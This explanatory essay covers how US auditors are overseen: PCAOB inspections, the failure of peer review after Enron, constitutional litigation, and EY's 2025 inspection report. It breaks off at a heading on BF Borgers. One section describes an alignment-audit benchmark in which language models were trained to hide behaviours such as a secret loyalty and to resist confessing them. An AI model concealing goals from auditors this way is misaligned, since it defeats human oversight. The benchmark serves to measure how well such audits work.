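# Oversight of auditors: PCAOB inspections, peer review, and whether AI alignment audits could be inspected

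## What an audit is and why auditors are checked

In a financial audit, an independent accounting firm examines a company's accounts. Managers prepare the accounts, which show what the company earned, owns and owes. The auditor tests them and gives a written opinion on whether they are fair. Most investors and lenders never see inside the company, so they rely on that opinion when deciding whether to trust the accounts.

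In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) checks whether auditors did their job properly. It inspects the firms that audit issuers, meaning companies whose securities trade publicly. Congress created the board in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices securities markets, oversees it. Other accountants review the firms that audit only private entities, and the United Kingdom has its own audit regulator. A second-tier body examines the work of auditors rather than that of the companies they audit. Some AI researchers now want one for the people who audit advanced AI models.

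### What a clean opinion promises

Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the standard on an auditor's general duties, management is responsible for the accounts and the auditor is responsible for expressing an opinion on them. An unqualified or "clean" opinion means that the accounts present the company's position fairly "in all material respects" under the applicable accounting rules. Under the US Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly altered the total mix of information. Accounts can therefore contain many small errors and still receive a clean opinion.

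An auditor who cannot give a clean opinion has three other options. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, a qualified opinion means the accounts are fair except for a particular matter. An adverse opinion means they are not fair. A disclaimer means the auditor could not gather enough evidence to form a view.

A clean opinion offers what the standards call reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. The auditor has to reduce audit risk, the risk of giving the wrong opinion on materially misstated accounts, to an "appropriately low level". AS 1000 attaches no number to that level. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, describe five percent as a common rule of thumb and know of no proposal for a lower threshold. An auditor who does everything right will therefore still occasionally give a clean opinion on materially misstated accounts. Because most companies'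 accounts are roughly in order, a clean opinion will also usually be right even if the auditor did almost no work.

### Testing revenue with fifty invoices

Auditors rarely check everything, since that would cost too much and take too long. They sample. Suppose a company records revenue of $1 million on 1,000 invoices. The auditor first settles on a tolerable misstatement, the largest error this one account can hold without making the accounts as a whole materially wrong once errors elsewhere join it. Say that it is $50,000. The auditor then pulls every twentieth invoice, 50 in all, and looks for evidence behind each one, such as a shipping record or a payment from the customer. (The figures come from two examples in the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the standard on sampling.)

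Suppose the 50 invoices turn out to overstate revenue by $3,000. It would be a mistake to stop there and call the error $3,000. The sample covers one twentieth of the invoices, so the auditor scales up:

$3,000 ÷ (50 / 1,000) = $60,000

The PCAOB's *AS 2810* requires the auditor to use a best estimate of the total misstatement, here the projection, and not just the errors found in the sample. Since $60,000 is more than $50,000, the auditor cannot accept the revenue figure as it stands, and would test further or ask management to correct it. If the sample had contained $500 of errors, the projection would be $10,000, and the auditor could reasonably accept the figure. A projection of $45,000 would make the decision harder, because the true error could easily be more than $50,000.

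Suppose dishonest managers have invented 20 invoices of $5,000 each, overstating revenue by $100,000, twice the tolerable amount. A random sample of 50 invoices will miss all 20 fakes about 35 percent of the time. Cutting that chance to 5 percent would take a sample of nearly 140. Real audits depend less on a single sample, because the auditor has other evidence about revenue and may properly take a smaller sample when other tests address the same question. But if those tests are weak, a sample of 50 is too small.

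A bigger sample also doesn't help with some kinds of error. Sales that the company left out of its books will never appear in a sample of recorded invoices. To find them, the auditor has to start from shipping documents and check whether each sale was recorded. An auditor can also examine a forged invoice and fail to recognise it. The PCAOB calls the risk of such errors nonsampling risk. Planning, supervision and a well-run firm can reduce it, but an outsider can't observe any of these.

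### Why a reader cannot tell a good audit from a bad one

The auditor records the sample's size, source and results in the work papers, the file that supports the opinion. The reader receives the opinion but not the work papers. The PCAOB's *AS 3101* prescribes the opinion's title, the order of its sections and most of its content, including a statement that the auditor examined evidence "on a test basis". That wording is the same whether the auditor examined 50 invoices or 140.

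In the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on the Auditor's Report* (2017), the PCAOB acknowledged that the auditor's report conveyed little of what the auditor had learned and had hardly changed since the 1940s. Its reform kept the pass/fail opinion and added "critical audit matters", short passages in which the auditor describes the hardest judgements in the audit and how the firm dealt with them. Audits of brokers, most investment companies, employee savings plans and emerging growth companies (a legal category for newer issuers) are exempt from this requirement. The passages give investors more to read, but the auditor writes them, and a careless auditor can still claim to have followed careful procedures.

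An audit report's usual statement that the firm followed PCAOB standards does not show investors whether it did. The SEC (2024) charged the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner with fraud after finding that this statement was false in audit reports included in more than 500 company filings. According to the SEC, staff had copied the previous year's work papers and changed the dates, and the files documented planning meetings that never happened. The firm and its owner settled without admitting or denying the findings.

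In a lecture at Maastricht University, the audit researcher Francis called audit firms "something of a black box" even to people who study them, because researchers can see little beyond the firms' organisational structure.

An issuer's audit committee, drawn from its board of directors, hires the auditor, and the company pays the fee. The auditor must be independent "both in fact and in appearance", but its customer is the company it audits. How much this biases the results is hard to measure in accounting, because nobody has the true accounts to compare with. It is easier to measure in pollution audits, because someone can go back to the chimney and measure again. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors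 who reported their emissions. The sample was 473 plants, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development policy. For 233 of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and had independent agencies repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they added a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new one, they reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment and how much from the repeat measurements. Auditors of listed companies also face more serious consequences from courts and regulators than the pollution auditors in Gujarat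 did. Still, the result is a reason to worry about clients choosing their own auditors.

There may be a similar effect in company accounts. An article in ProMarket, an economics publication, compares companies just above and just below the size at which an audit becomes compulsory. Those just above it hire one of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) less often than the choices of voluntarily audited companies just below it would predict. A company that buys an audit because the law requires one may not care much about its quality. But hiring a Big Four firm is only a rough measure of audit quality, so this evidence is weaker than the experiment.

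Time exposes only some bad audits, because many frauds are never discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated the undetected share by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, which came under extra scrutiny after the audit firm collapsed. If those clients were no more likely to commit fraud than other companies, the extra frauds found among them indicate how much ordinary scrutiny misses. The paper estimated that only about one fraud in three comes to light in normal times, and that roughly 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in a given year. The undetected share is a lower bound, since even the extra scrutiny presumably missed some frauds. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied fraud cases reported at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, and found that detection depended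 on employees, the media and industry regulators, not on investors, the SEC or auditors.

Doxey and colleagues conclude that audit quality at public companies is higher than people generally think. They judge an audit by whether the opinion was accurate, a test that regulators have derided as simplistic. Accurate opinions are what investors want in the end, but accuracy is a lenient test of the auditor. If one large company in ten has bad accounts, an auditor who signs everything unread is right nine times in ten. To find out whether the auditor would have caught the bad accounts, someone has to look at the audit work itself.

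### Four ways of checking an auditor

Investors who lose money can sue, and their lawyers can then demand the work papers and question the people who wrote them. This lets the lawyers examine one audit engagement (one audit of one client for one year) in great detail. But a lawsuit requires a loss and a defendant worth suing, so bad work on a company that never fails does not lead to one. According to *Why are auditors blamed when something goes wrong?*, a paper on blame after corporate failures, the profession and academics usually offer two explanations for the blame, that the public does not understand what auditing is and that the audit firm has a "deep pocket". Neither explanation has much to do with the quality of the audit.

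Enforcement by a regulator also tends to come late, but it has more force. Enforcement teams see almost everything about the firms they decide to investigate, though very little about others. In the BF Borgers case, the SEC found that at least 75 percent of the relevant filings by the firm's 369 clients contained audits or reviews that fell short of the standards. BF Borgers paid $12 million, its owner paid $2 million, and both accepted permanent suspension from practising before the SEC. The filings ran from January 2021 to June 2023, and the charges came in May 2024, after investors had relied on the firm's work for years.

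In peer review, another accounting firm examines a selection of the auditor's work under rules that the profession writes. The selection can include engagements where nothing has gone wrong. The reviewer knows the trade and can see the work papers. But the arrangement makes people uneasy because the reviewer earns a living from the same kind of work and will need a review in turn.

Routine inspection also follows a regular schedule, but an outside body does it instead of a fellow accountant. The PCAOB's main legal duties are to register audit firms, set auditing standards, inspect the firms, and investigate and punish them, according to *Financial Assurance* (2024), a chapter of a report on AI accountability by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency. Foley's *Notes from an evening with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, two lawyers' account of a talk with a PCAOB board member,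 describes two inspection tracks. On one, inspectors look at the whole firm, including how it trains and pays its people. On the other, they review individual engagements, 50 to 60 a year at each of the Big Four, chosen largely by risk.

Inspectors thus see audit files from companies that are still healthy, which lawsuits and enforcement seldom reach. They also have hindsight, and the possibility of inspection gives auditors a reason to do the work. But inspectors see only the engagements they pick, and mostly what the auditor wrote down. They do not return to the company to recount inventory. Their findings on each engagement go to the audit firm, and the client's board may never hear of them unless it asks.

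### The same problem in alignment audits

An alignment audit is an examination of an AI model for behaviour or goals that its developer did not intend, such as deception or sabotage. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "audit" more broadly, to include a developer's security and how it makes safety decisions. They want policymakers to set up a PCAOB-style "auditor of auditors" for the whole field. One of their complaints, which has a parallel in accounting, is that the developer can substantially influence when an outside assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published.

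If an audit finds nothing wrong with a model, either the model is sound or the audit was weak, and the reader cannot tell which. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an audit misses a problem that is there. It used 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess it. An AI agent investigated the models, with ten guesses per attempt. It named the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0 percent with the best extra tool. A technique meant to make the models more honest lowered the figure to 22.3 percent. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so every miss was a failure of the audit. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might well do better. Behaviours that arise by accident in training could also be easier or harder to spot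 than planted ones. But the wide variation between tools carries over to real audits. The choice of tool alone moved the success rate from 22 to 58 percent on the same models, and with a real model nobody knows in advance what the audit should find.

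## Enron, Arthur Andersen and the creation of the PCAOB

Until 2002, the accounting profession did most of the checking of listed companies' auditors. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's national association, wrote the auditing standards. In 1977, while two congressional subcommittees were investigating the large accounting firms, the AICPA set up the SEC Practice Section for firms with issuer clients and made regular peer review a condition of membership. Membership was voluntary until 1990, when the AICPA began requiring it for firms that audited issuers.

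### How the big firms reviewed one another

Every three years, another firm reviewed each member firm. Only the largest firms (eight in 1977, five by 2001) had the staff to review a firm of their size, so they reviewed one another. The reviewers visited a selection of offices, read the work papers for a sample of engagements and tested the firm's quality control system, which covered training, staffing, supervision and monitoring. Then they gave an opinion on that system. A clean report meant the system gave reasonable assurance that the firm was following professional standards. Reviewers listed lesser weaknesses in a separate letter, and the firm replied in writing with what it would fix.

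A Public Oversight Board, most of whose members came from outside the profession, oversaw the programme. A firm sued over an alleged audit failure reported the lawsuit to a separate committee, which considered whether the firm's quality control needed repair but did not decide whether the audit had been deficient.

Defenders of peer review had a reasonable case. Judging whether an auditor tested enough invoices, or accepted a weak explanation from management, takes auditing experience. A firm may also be more candid with a colleague who wants to help it improve than with an official who can fine it. And the reviews cost taxpayers nothing. The defenders' best evidence came in August 2000 from a panel that the Public Oversight Board had appointed at the SEC's request. Its reviewers examined 126 audits of listed companies by the eight largest firms, in more depth than an ordinary peer review.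 The panel concluded that audit quality was fundamentally sound, although it wanted auditors to do much more to look for fraud.

Critics called the arrangement self-regulation because the profession wrote the rules, supplied the reviewers and paid for the Public Oversight Board. Each large firm knew that another would soon be reading its files, so writing a harsh report was risky. None of the largest firms is known to have failed a review in a quarter of a century. Reviewers could not fine anybody, and the SEC Practice Section's harshest penalty was expulsion. In 2000 the SEC wanted the board to examine whether firms were obeying the rules on independence from their clients, but the section refused to pay for it.

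### The Enron audits and the shredding

Arthur Andersen, one of the Big Five accounting firms, had audited Enron since the energy company was formed in 1985. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services.

A careful reviewer could have questioned some of the judgements that Andersen got wrong. In the 1997 audit, Andersen proposed corrections that would have cut Enron's profit by $51 million, nearly half of the $105 million in net income that Enron reported that year. Enron declined to make them, and Andersen signed a clean opinion anyway on the ground that the amount was immaterial. Few investors would have considered a reduction of that size immaterial, but Andersen's chief executive later told Congress that the firm had compared the $51 million with a "normalized" earnings figure, which was much larger.

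Other mistakes were more basic. Enron issued its own shares to entities it had helped create, took promissory notes in return, and counted the notes as an increase in shareholders' equity, which accounting rules do not allow before the cash arrives. The overstatement was $172 million in the audited accounts for 2000 and reached $1 billion by mid-2001. Andersen's internal checks also failed under pressure from Enron. Carl Bass, a partner in the group that advised audit teams on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's transactions. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters.

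In October 2001 Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and cut its equity by $1.2 billion. In November it restated four years of accounts and erased nearly $600 million of past profit. It filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

Meanwhile Andersen's staff were destroying documents. The firm's policy was to keep the papers that supported an audit opinion and discard drafts and notes, but to stop discarding them once litigation threatened. On 12 October an Andersen lawyer suggested reminding the Enron team of the policy. On 23 October, after the SEC had begun asking Enron questions, the lead partner, David Duncan, told the team to follow it. Staff in Houston shredded paper and deleted emails until 9 November, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena.

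### Deloitte's clean report on Andersen

Andersen's three-yearly peer review fell due in autumn 2001, and Deloitte carried it out. Around the turn of 2001–02, weeks after Enron's bankruptcy, Deloitte reported that Andersen's quality control system gave reasonable assurance that the firm was complying with professional standards. The review did not cover the Enron audit, because the programme's rules sent audits in litigation to the committee that handled lawsuits.

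Andersen had more than 2,000 issuer clients, and peer review could have worked tolerably across most of those audits and still failed terribly on one, so the report doesn't prove that peer review was worthless. The law professors Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey compared the large firms in 2004 and found that Andersen's clients had not restated their accounts significantly more often than those of its rivals. Deloitte may have been right that Andersen was about as good as other big firms. If so, the standard the firms applied to one another was low enough for an audit like Enron's to happen at any of them.

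In January 2002 the SEC's chairman, Harvey Pitt, proposed a new private body to discipline auditors. He had not consulted the Public Oversight Board, which then voted to disband.

### A conviction that did not stand

In March 2002 federal prosecutors announced the indictment of Andersen itself for obstruction of justice. They had to show that the firm had "corruptly" persuaded its employees to destroy documents to keep them from an official proceeding. A jury in Houston convicted the firm on 15 June. Clients had been leaving for months, and at the end of August Andersen, which had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, stopped auditing issuers.

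On 31 May 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*. The trial judge had told the jurors that they could convict even if Andersen honestly believed its conduct was lawful. The Court held that a person who "corruptly" persuades others must be conscious of doing wrong, and that the jury should have been required to link the shredding to a particular proceeding. The reversal rested on these errors in the instructions and was not a finding of innocence, but prosecutors chose not to retry the case. Many accounts omit the reversal, including an article critical of the PCAOB that a former member of its board wrote for the Cato Institute.

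The criminal case that put Arthur Andersen out of business was about its staff destroying Enron documents. Neither the jury nor the Supreme Court ruled on the quality of the Enron audits. Congress considered whether the system for checking auditors had worked.

### What the Sarbanes–Oxley Act changed

Congress was already working on a bill in June 2002, when the telecoms company WorldCom, also an Andersen client, admitted hiding $3.8 billion of expenses. President Bush signed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on 30 July. The Act created the PCAOB, whose powers match the complaints about peer review fairly closely.

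A firm must register with the PCAOB before it may audit an issuer, and must agree to provide documents and testimony on request. A firm that loses its registration can no longer audit issuers, whereas expulsion from the AICPA's former SEC Practice Section did not by itself take away a firm's legal right to sign audit reports.

The PCAOB took over the job of writing auditing standards for issuers from the AICPA, the accountants' professional association. Its standards need SEC approval. Auditors no longer have the final say on how much work an audit requires.

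Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the PCAOB's own staff replaced rival firms as reviewers of audit firms. They inspect firms with more than 100 issuer clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The Act also lets them examine engagements that are in litigation, an exclusion from peer review that had kept Deloitte from examining the Enron audit.

The PCAOB can fine firms and individuals, bar people from audit work and revoke a firm's registration, whereas peer reviewers could only ask for improvements. The maximum fine for a firm's intentional or reckless misconduct was originally $15 million.

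Issuers and brokers fund the PCAOB through annual fees, which for issuers are proportional to their size. The fees total $306.0 million for 2026, of which issuers pay $280.3 million (SEC, 2026). Audit firms cannot cut off this funding the way they cut off the Public Oversight Board's.

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members, who must work full time. Exactly two must be current or former certified public accountants, so the profession cannot hold a majority.

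The last two features have attracted the most criticism. The article for the Cato Institute argues that a levy on more than 8,400 companies frees the board from the spending limits that Congress places on an agency or members place on an industry body. It notes that the budget rose 40 percent between 2022 and 2025 with the SEC's approval. This is a fair objection, though the SEC insisted on restraint for 2026 and approved a budget 9.4 percent smaller than the year before. The article also argues that the board lacks recent audit experience because only two of its five members are accountants. The Act set that limit deliberately to keep the profession from controlling its regulator, which Congress had just seen fail. The limit does reduce the board's expertise.

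Williams (2021), who was a deputy director at the PCAOB for 15 years, argues in *The Alchemy of Effective Auditor Regulation* that registration does little to keep weak firms out. She calls it a vestige of self-regulation because its design descends from the old membership form. BF Borgers gives her argument some support, since it was registered with the PCAOB while its staff changed the dates on old work papers.

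The Act also barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and it required the audit committee, rather than management, to hire and pay the auditor. Peer review continues for audits of private entities under an AICPA programme.

### Private corporation or part of the government?

Congress set up the PCAOB as a private nonprofit corporation and stated in the Act that it is not a government agency. This let it pay far more than the civil service does, which helps it compete with large audit firms for staff. But the board makes binding rules and punishes people who break them, as governments do, so an audit firm that objected to its inspection was bound to question the board's authority eventually.

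Beckstead and Watts, a small Nevada firm, sued the PCAOB in 2006 along with a campaign group, the Free Enterprise Fund. The PCAOB had inspected the firm, published a critical report and opened a formal investigation. The case reached the Supreme Court as *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010). Both sides accepted that for constitutional purposes the board was part of the government and its members were federal officers. The dispute was about who could fire them. Under the Act, the SEC could remove a board member only for good cause, such as wilful abuse of authority. The Court assumed that the president, in turn, could remove an SEC commissioner only for good cause. So if the president thought the board had acted wrongly, he could not dismiss its members, or dismiss the commissioners for declining to remove them.

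The Court held, by five votes to four, that giving board members two layers of protection from removal was unconstitutional. It struck out the clause that protected them and left the rest of the Act standing, so the SEC can now dismiss them at will. It also rejected the argument that the SEC had no power to appoint them. The accounting firm won on the constitutional point but gained little, because inspections continued as before. The ruling mattered more to the board's members. In June 2021, for instance, the SEC removed the board's chair, William Duhnke.

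The remaining layer of protection against removal may now be going too. In June 2026 the Supreme Court widened the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Stohr (2026), in *Supreme Court expands president's power to fire officials*, expected the decision to put potentially dozens of agencies under White House control. If it applies to the SEC, a president could replace commissioners at will, and they could replace the PCAOB's members at will. Sarbanes–Oxley protected the board well from the firms it inspects, but these rulings leave it much less protected from politicians.

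### Doe v. PCAOB

The 2010 case did not change the board's disciplinary process. PCAOB staff bring the charges, a hearing officer employed by the PCAOB hears them, and the board decides. The accused can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court of appeals. There is no jury, and the proceedings normally stay confidential until they are over.

In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that people the SEC accuses of fraud have a right to a jury trial when it seeks civil penalties. Auditors facing discipline saw the ruling as a chance to challenge the PCAOB's enforcement powers. Thomson Reuters' *After Jarkesy, three auditor suits test the PCAOB's enforcement powers* describes three overlapping suits, all brought with lawyers from the New Civil Liberties Alliance, a group that had already beaten the SEC and other regulators in court. An anonymous accounting firm brought one of the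 suits and dropped it in September 2025 after settling with the board, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB and Anonymous Accounting Firm Stipulate to Dismissal of Case* (2025).

Two individual accountants continued to litigate in the federal district court in Washington as *Doe v. PCAOB*. King & Spalding's *D.C. Circuit Affirms Denial of Pseudonymity in Constitutional Challenge* (2026) says they challenged the board's funding, the appointment of its officers and their protection from removal, and its system of adjudication. New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Seeks to Stop Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's Unlawful Prosecutions* (2025) called the disciplinary cases "secret prosecutions" that threatened its clients' livelihoods. The argument that the accountants were entitled to a jury was probably the most serious. But *Jarkesy* depended on how closely the SEC's fraud charges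 resembled an ordinary lawsuit for fraud, and a charge of breaking auditing standards less obviously resembles anything a jury traditionally decided.

The Justice Department had intervened under President Biden to defend the Act. It kept doing so under President Trump, as Bloomberg Law's *Trump DOJ Defends Audit Board That Survived GOP Elimination Bid* (2025) reported, even though House Republicans had tried earlier that year to abolish the board.

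The first appeal was over a side issue, whether one of the accountants could keep his name out of the case. He wanted anonymity because a known disciplinary charge would make him "damaged goods" in the profession. The district court refused, and on 9 June 2026 the appeals court in Washington upheld that decision. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Pseudonymity for Accountant Challenging Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Disciplinary Proceedings* (2026), the court noted that he had offered only general statements about harm, and that his arguments concerned the board's existence and not just his own case.

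On 30 September 2026 the district court ruled for the PCAOB, denying the accountants' motion for summary judgment (a request to win without a trial) and granting the board's own (Plotnick 2026). The ruling gives the accountants no ground for stopping the disciplinary cases, but it does not bind other courts, and an appeal could reopen all of it. No appeal had been reported by early November. The accountants have until the end of November 2026 to file one, because the rules allow 60 days when the United States is a party.

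On 3 November three accountants from Southeast Asia sued the PCAOB in the same court on narrower grounds. They say the board exceeded its powers by requiring them to fly to Washington at their own expense or face sanctions (Perera, 2026, *Asia-Based Accountants Say PCAOB Overstepped Authority*). They can win that argument without persuading a judge that the PCAOB is unconstitutional.

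## How a PCAOB inspection works

Ernst & Young LLP (EY), the American member firm of one of the Big Four networks, audits far more than 100 issuers, so the PCAOB inspects it every year. The PCAOB's report on the 2025 inspection, *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026), is dated 22 July and came out on 13 August. The inspectors looked mostly at audits of accounts for financial years ending in 2024, and EY will have signed many of the opinions on those audits in early 2025. Investors therefore waited about a year and a half for the inspectors' findings.

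How often a firm is inspected depends on the number of its clients, not their size, so a firm with a few partners and many tiny clients can be inspected every year, as EY is. The PCAOB's *Non-Affiliated Firms Inspection Data* lists eight US firms outside the global networks that had annual inspections, including BF Borgers, which the SEC shut down in 2024.

### Choosing what to read

The inspectors reviewed 64 EY audits in 2025, and EY had no say in which ones. EY told them in another context that 62 issuers were about 4 percent of its issuer audits, which implies a total of around 1,500. The inspectors therefore reviewed roughly one audit in 25.

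The inspectors picked 48 of the 64 audits by risk, usually because they thought the company's accounts were more likely than most to contain a material misstatement. They picked 12 at random, so that no EY team could assume its audit would not be inspected. A separate "target team" chose the last four to look into particular topics, such as audit work that EY had sent to service centres abroad.

Picking audits by risk is a sensible way to find bad ones, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are. An audit counts as deficient if it has at least one Part I.A deficiency, a gap so significant that the PCAOB believes the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion when it signed. Across the 2023, 2024 and 2025 inspections, 39 of the 139 EY audits picked by risk were deficient (28 percent), against 4 of the other 48 (8 percent). The overall deficiency rate among EY's inspected audits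 is therefore probably higher than the share of all its audits with serious gaps. The random picks would give a fairer estimate if there were more of them. None of the 12 in 2025 was deficient, but even if one in ten of EY's audits were, 12 random picks would include no deficient audits more than a quarter of the time.

The inspectors also read only part of each file. They looked at revenue in 42 of the 64 audits, inventory in 20, and goodwill and other intangible assets in 14. These accounts tend to be large or to depend on difficult estimates. For each area they chose, they read the work papers and interviewed the people who had done the work. If an EY team made mistakes in an area the inspectors did not choose, the inspectors would not know. The PCAOB warns readers in its *2026 Inspection Procedures* not to take its silence about an audit as assurance.

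Inspectors examine the firm-wide quality control system. They may look at whether the firm pays and promotes partners for good audits or for winning business, how it decides which clients are too risky, and how it supervises the foreign affiliates that do part of the work. They can also inspect an audit that the firm's internal reviewers have already checked and compare the results. If the internal reviewers passed an audit with a serious deficiency, the firm has a problem with its reviewers as well as with that audit.

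### The foreign profits of Issuer C

The PCAOB included three of the 64 audits in Part I.A of its report. It withholds clients' names, so it lists the companies as Issuers A, B and C and gives the industry of each.

Issuer C is an information technology company whose foreign subsidiaries had earned profits they had not yet paid to the parent. US accounting rules normally require a company to record a liability for the tax it will owe when it receives such profits. A company may omit the liability if it intends to keep the profits invested abroad indefinitely, and Issuer C omitted it. The rules require evidence of specific plans, because otherwise a company could remove the liability from its balance sheet and raise its reported profit just by stating that intention.

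EY had to check this claim in two ways because it was giving two opinions, one on the accounts and one on the company's internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent and catch errors in its accounts. Auditors of larger issuers must give both opinions, and 59 of the 64 EY audits included both.

AS 2201, the standard on auditing controls, requires the auditor to test the controls that matter to its opinion on them. EY did not identify or test any control over the reinvestment plans. One such control might have been a yearly review by the company's finance staff, comparing the subsidiaries' cash with their investment budgets. For the opinion on the accounts, AS 2301 requires audit work that addresses the assessed risk of misstatement. EY evaluated the evidence for the plans only by asking management about them, and inquiry alone is not sufficient under AS 1105, the PCAOB's standard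 on audit evidence. EY could also have read board minutes or the subsidiaries' budgets, or checked whether the company had brought foreign cash home in earlier years.

Issuer C may well have had good plans. The inspectors did not claim otherwise and had no basis to, because they see only the records the auditor kept and what the company has published. They cannot question the company's managers or examine its books.

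The published finding on Issuer B, a consumer company, was narrower still and concerned only EY's audit of the company's controls. The company owed its customers sales incentives and estimated how much it had yet to pay. Its managers reviewed the estimate, including the customer budgets behind it, and EY tested that review as a control. But EY did not examine what the managers did to decide whether the budgets were reasonable, even though it had identified revenue as a fraud risk.

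### What a deficiency does and does not mean

A deficient audit is an audit with too little evidence behind it, and its opinion may still be right, as clean opinions usually are.

EY had 40 audits in Part I.A across its 2023 and 2024 inspections. After the inspectors' work, EY revised its report on the company's controls in four of them. One of those four companies also restated its accounts, and another corrected a disclosure. None of the three audits in the 2025 report had led to such a correction. These figures count only errors that somebody found, so the true number could be higher.

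The PCAOB treats a Part I.A deficiency as something its inspectors have reported, not as a decision that the firm broke the rules in a way that deserves punishment. Inspectors can refer a serious case to the PCAOB's enforcement staff or to the SEC. More often, the firm has to repair the audit by doing the missing work or by telling the company that its accounts need to change. Inspectors may later check a sample of these repairs.

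### Arguing with the inspectors

An inspector who thinks something is missing from a file first raises it with the firm, which can explain or produce more of its documentation. If the inspector still thinks there is a gap, the firm gets a written comment form and may answer in writing. The staff then decide whether to include the matter in the report.

The firm next receives a draft of the whole report and has 30 days to send the board its objections. King & Spalding's *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* (2026), a law firm's advice to auditors, points out that the board can change any finding for any reason, including that the staff read a standard too strictly. If the board drops or corrects something, it routinely agrees to keep the firm's comments on that point confidential, so readers of the final report cannot tell what the draft contained.

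A firm that disagrees with a finding in the PCAOB's final inspection report can ask the SEC to review it under section 104(h) of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act and the SEC's Rule 140. The firm must already have objected to the finding in writing, unless the finding was missing from the draft report. It has 30 days from receiving the final report to request a review, and the SEC then has 30 days to decide whether to take the case. If it does, the PCAOB has 15 days to respond, and the SEC must rule within 75 days of taking the case unless it finds good cause for more time. The SEC can overturn a finding only if the finding is "arbitrary and capricious" or conflicts with the Act. This is a hard test to meet, because a finding can be debatable and still be reasonable.

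While the SEC considers the case, the PCAOB publishes the report with the disputed passages redacted. Several firms have recently asked for such a review. After TAAD LLP did so, the PCAOB first published its report with redactions and later restored the text. In the case of Mancera, EY's member firm in Mexico, the PCAOB reissued the report with the redactions still in place and a new label that no longer described the matter as pending. King & Spalding, a law firm that represents accounting firms in these disputes, takes this to mean that Mancera won. It has a commercial interest in its claim that there has "never been a better time" to object. It also advises accounting firms to ask the SEC for an order removing the redactions themselves, so that clients never learn that a finding existed. If the SEC granted such orders, the public would lose its only sign that a finding had been overturned.

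Outsiders cannot tell whether EY objected to anything in its 2025 draft inspection report. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), a commentator notes that the PCAOB dated its Deloitte and KPMG reports 21 May, its PwC report 12 June and its EY report 22 July, although all four had shared one date the year before. He suspects that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings, but concedes that he is speculating. No redacted version of a Big Four report appeared, which makes an SEC review a less likely explanation. There would be no redacted version whether the board removed findings or the reports were innocently delayed, so the dates are weak evidence for his suspicion. The Act makes the firms' discussions with the board about draft reports confidential, but the firms are allowed to tell their clients' audit committees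 what a draft contained.

### The rest of the report

Part I.B lists rule violations that do not undermine the audit opinion. In one of the 64 audits, EY had left relevant work papers out of the final file. In six of the 59 audits that covered controls, EY had told the audit committee in writing that it found no significant deficiencies in the company's controls. Auditing standards forbid that statement because an audit of controls is designed to catch only the most severe weaknesses, so the statement could falsely reassure the committee.

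Part I.C covers independence from clients. Over 12 months, EY counted 105 instances, across 62 issuers, in which the firm or its people may have broken independence rules. Of these, 73 concerned investments in audit clients, and in 36 of those the investor was a member of an audit team. EY found and reported all 105 itself, and the PCAOB found no others. EY concluded that it had remained objective in every case where it was the lead auditor, and the PCAOB did not evaluate the reasons for the possible breaches. The number of instances is a poor basis for ranking firms, because a firm that barely monitors its staff's investments will have few to report.

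Part II is for criticisms of the firm's quality control system. In the public version of EY's report, it contains only a standard explanation of the section's purpose, so readers cannot tell whether the inspectors had any criticisms.

### Twelve months to fix things in private

Section 104(g)(2) of the Act keeps criticisms of a firm's quality control out of the public report for 12 months. The board then publishes only the criticisms that the firm hasn't addressed to the board's satisfaction.

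The arrangement gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, since few want clients to read that their audits as a whole are unreliable. It also lets a firm discuss its weaknesses with the regulator without supplying material to lawyers who are suing it. But the firm goes on signing audit opinions during those 12 months, and its clients can't see the part of the report they would most like to read. A Part I.A deficiency concerns one unnamed company, while a flaw in how the firm trains or supervises its people could affect hundreds. Any such criticism in EY's 2025 report would stay private until at least 22 July 2027, more than two years after EY signed most of the audits the inspectors examined. A firm can also ask the SEC to review the board's decision that its fixes were inadequate, and the criticism stays secret during the review.

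On 1 September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) published further portions of two earlier inspection reports because the firms had not dealt with quality control problems to its satisfaction within the 12 months allowed. The public can read what inspectors think of a firm as a whole only in expanded reports like these. One of the most alarming is about BF Borgers.

### What the inspectors knew about BF Borgers

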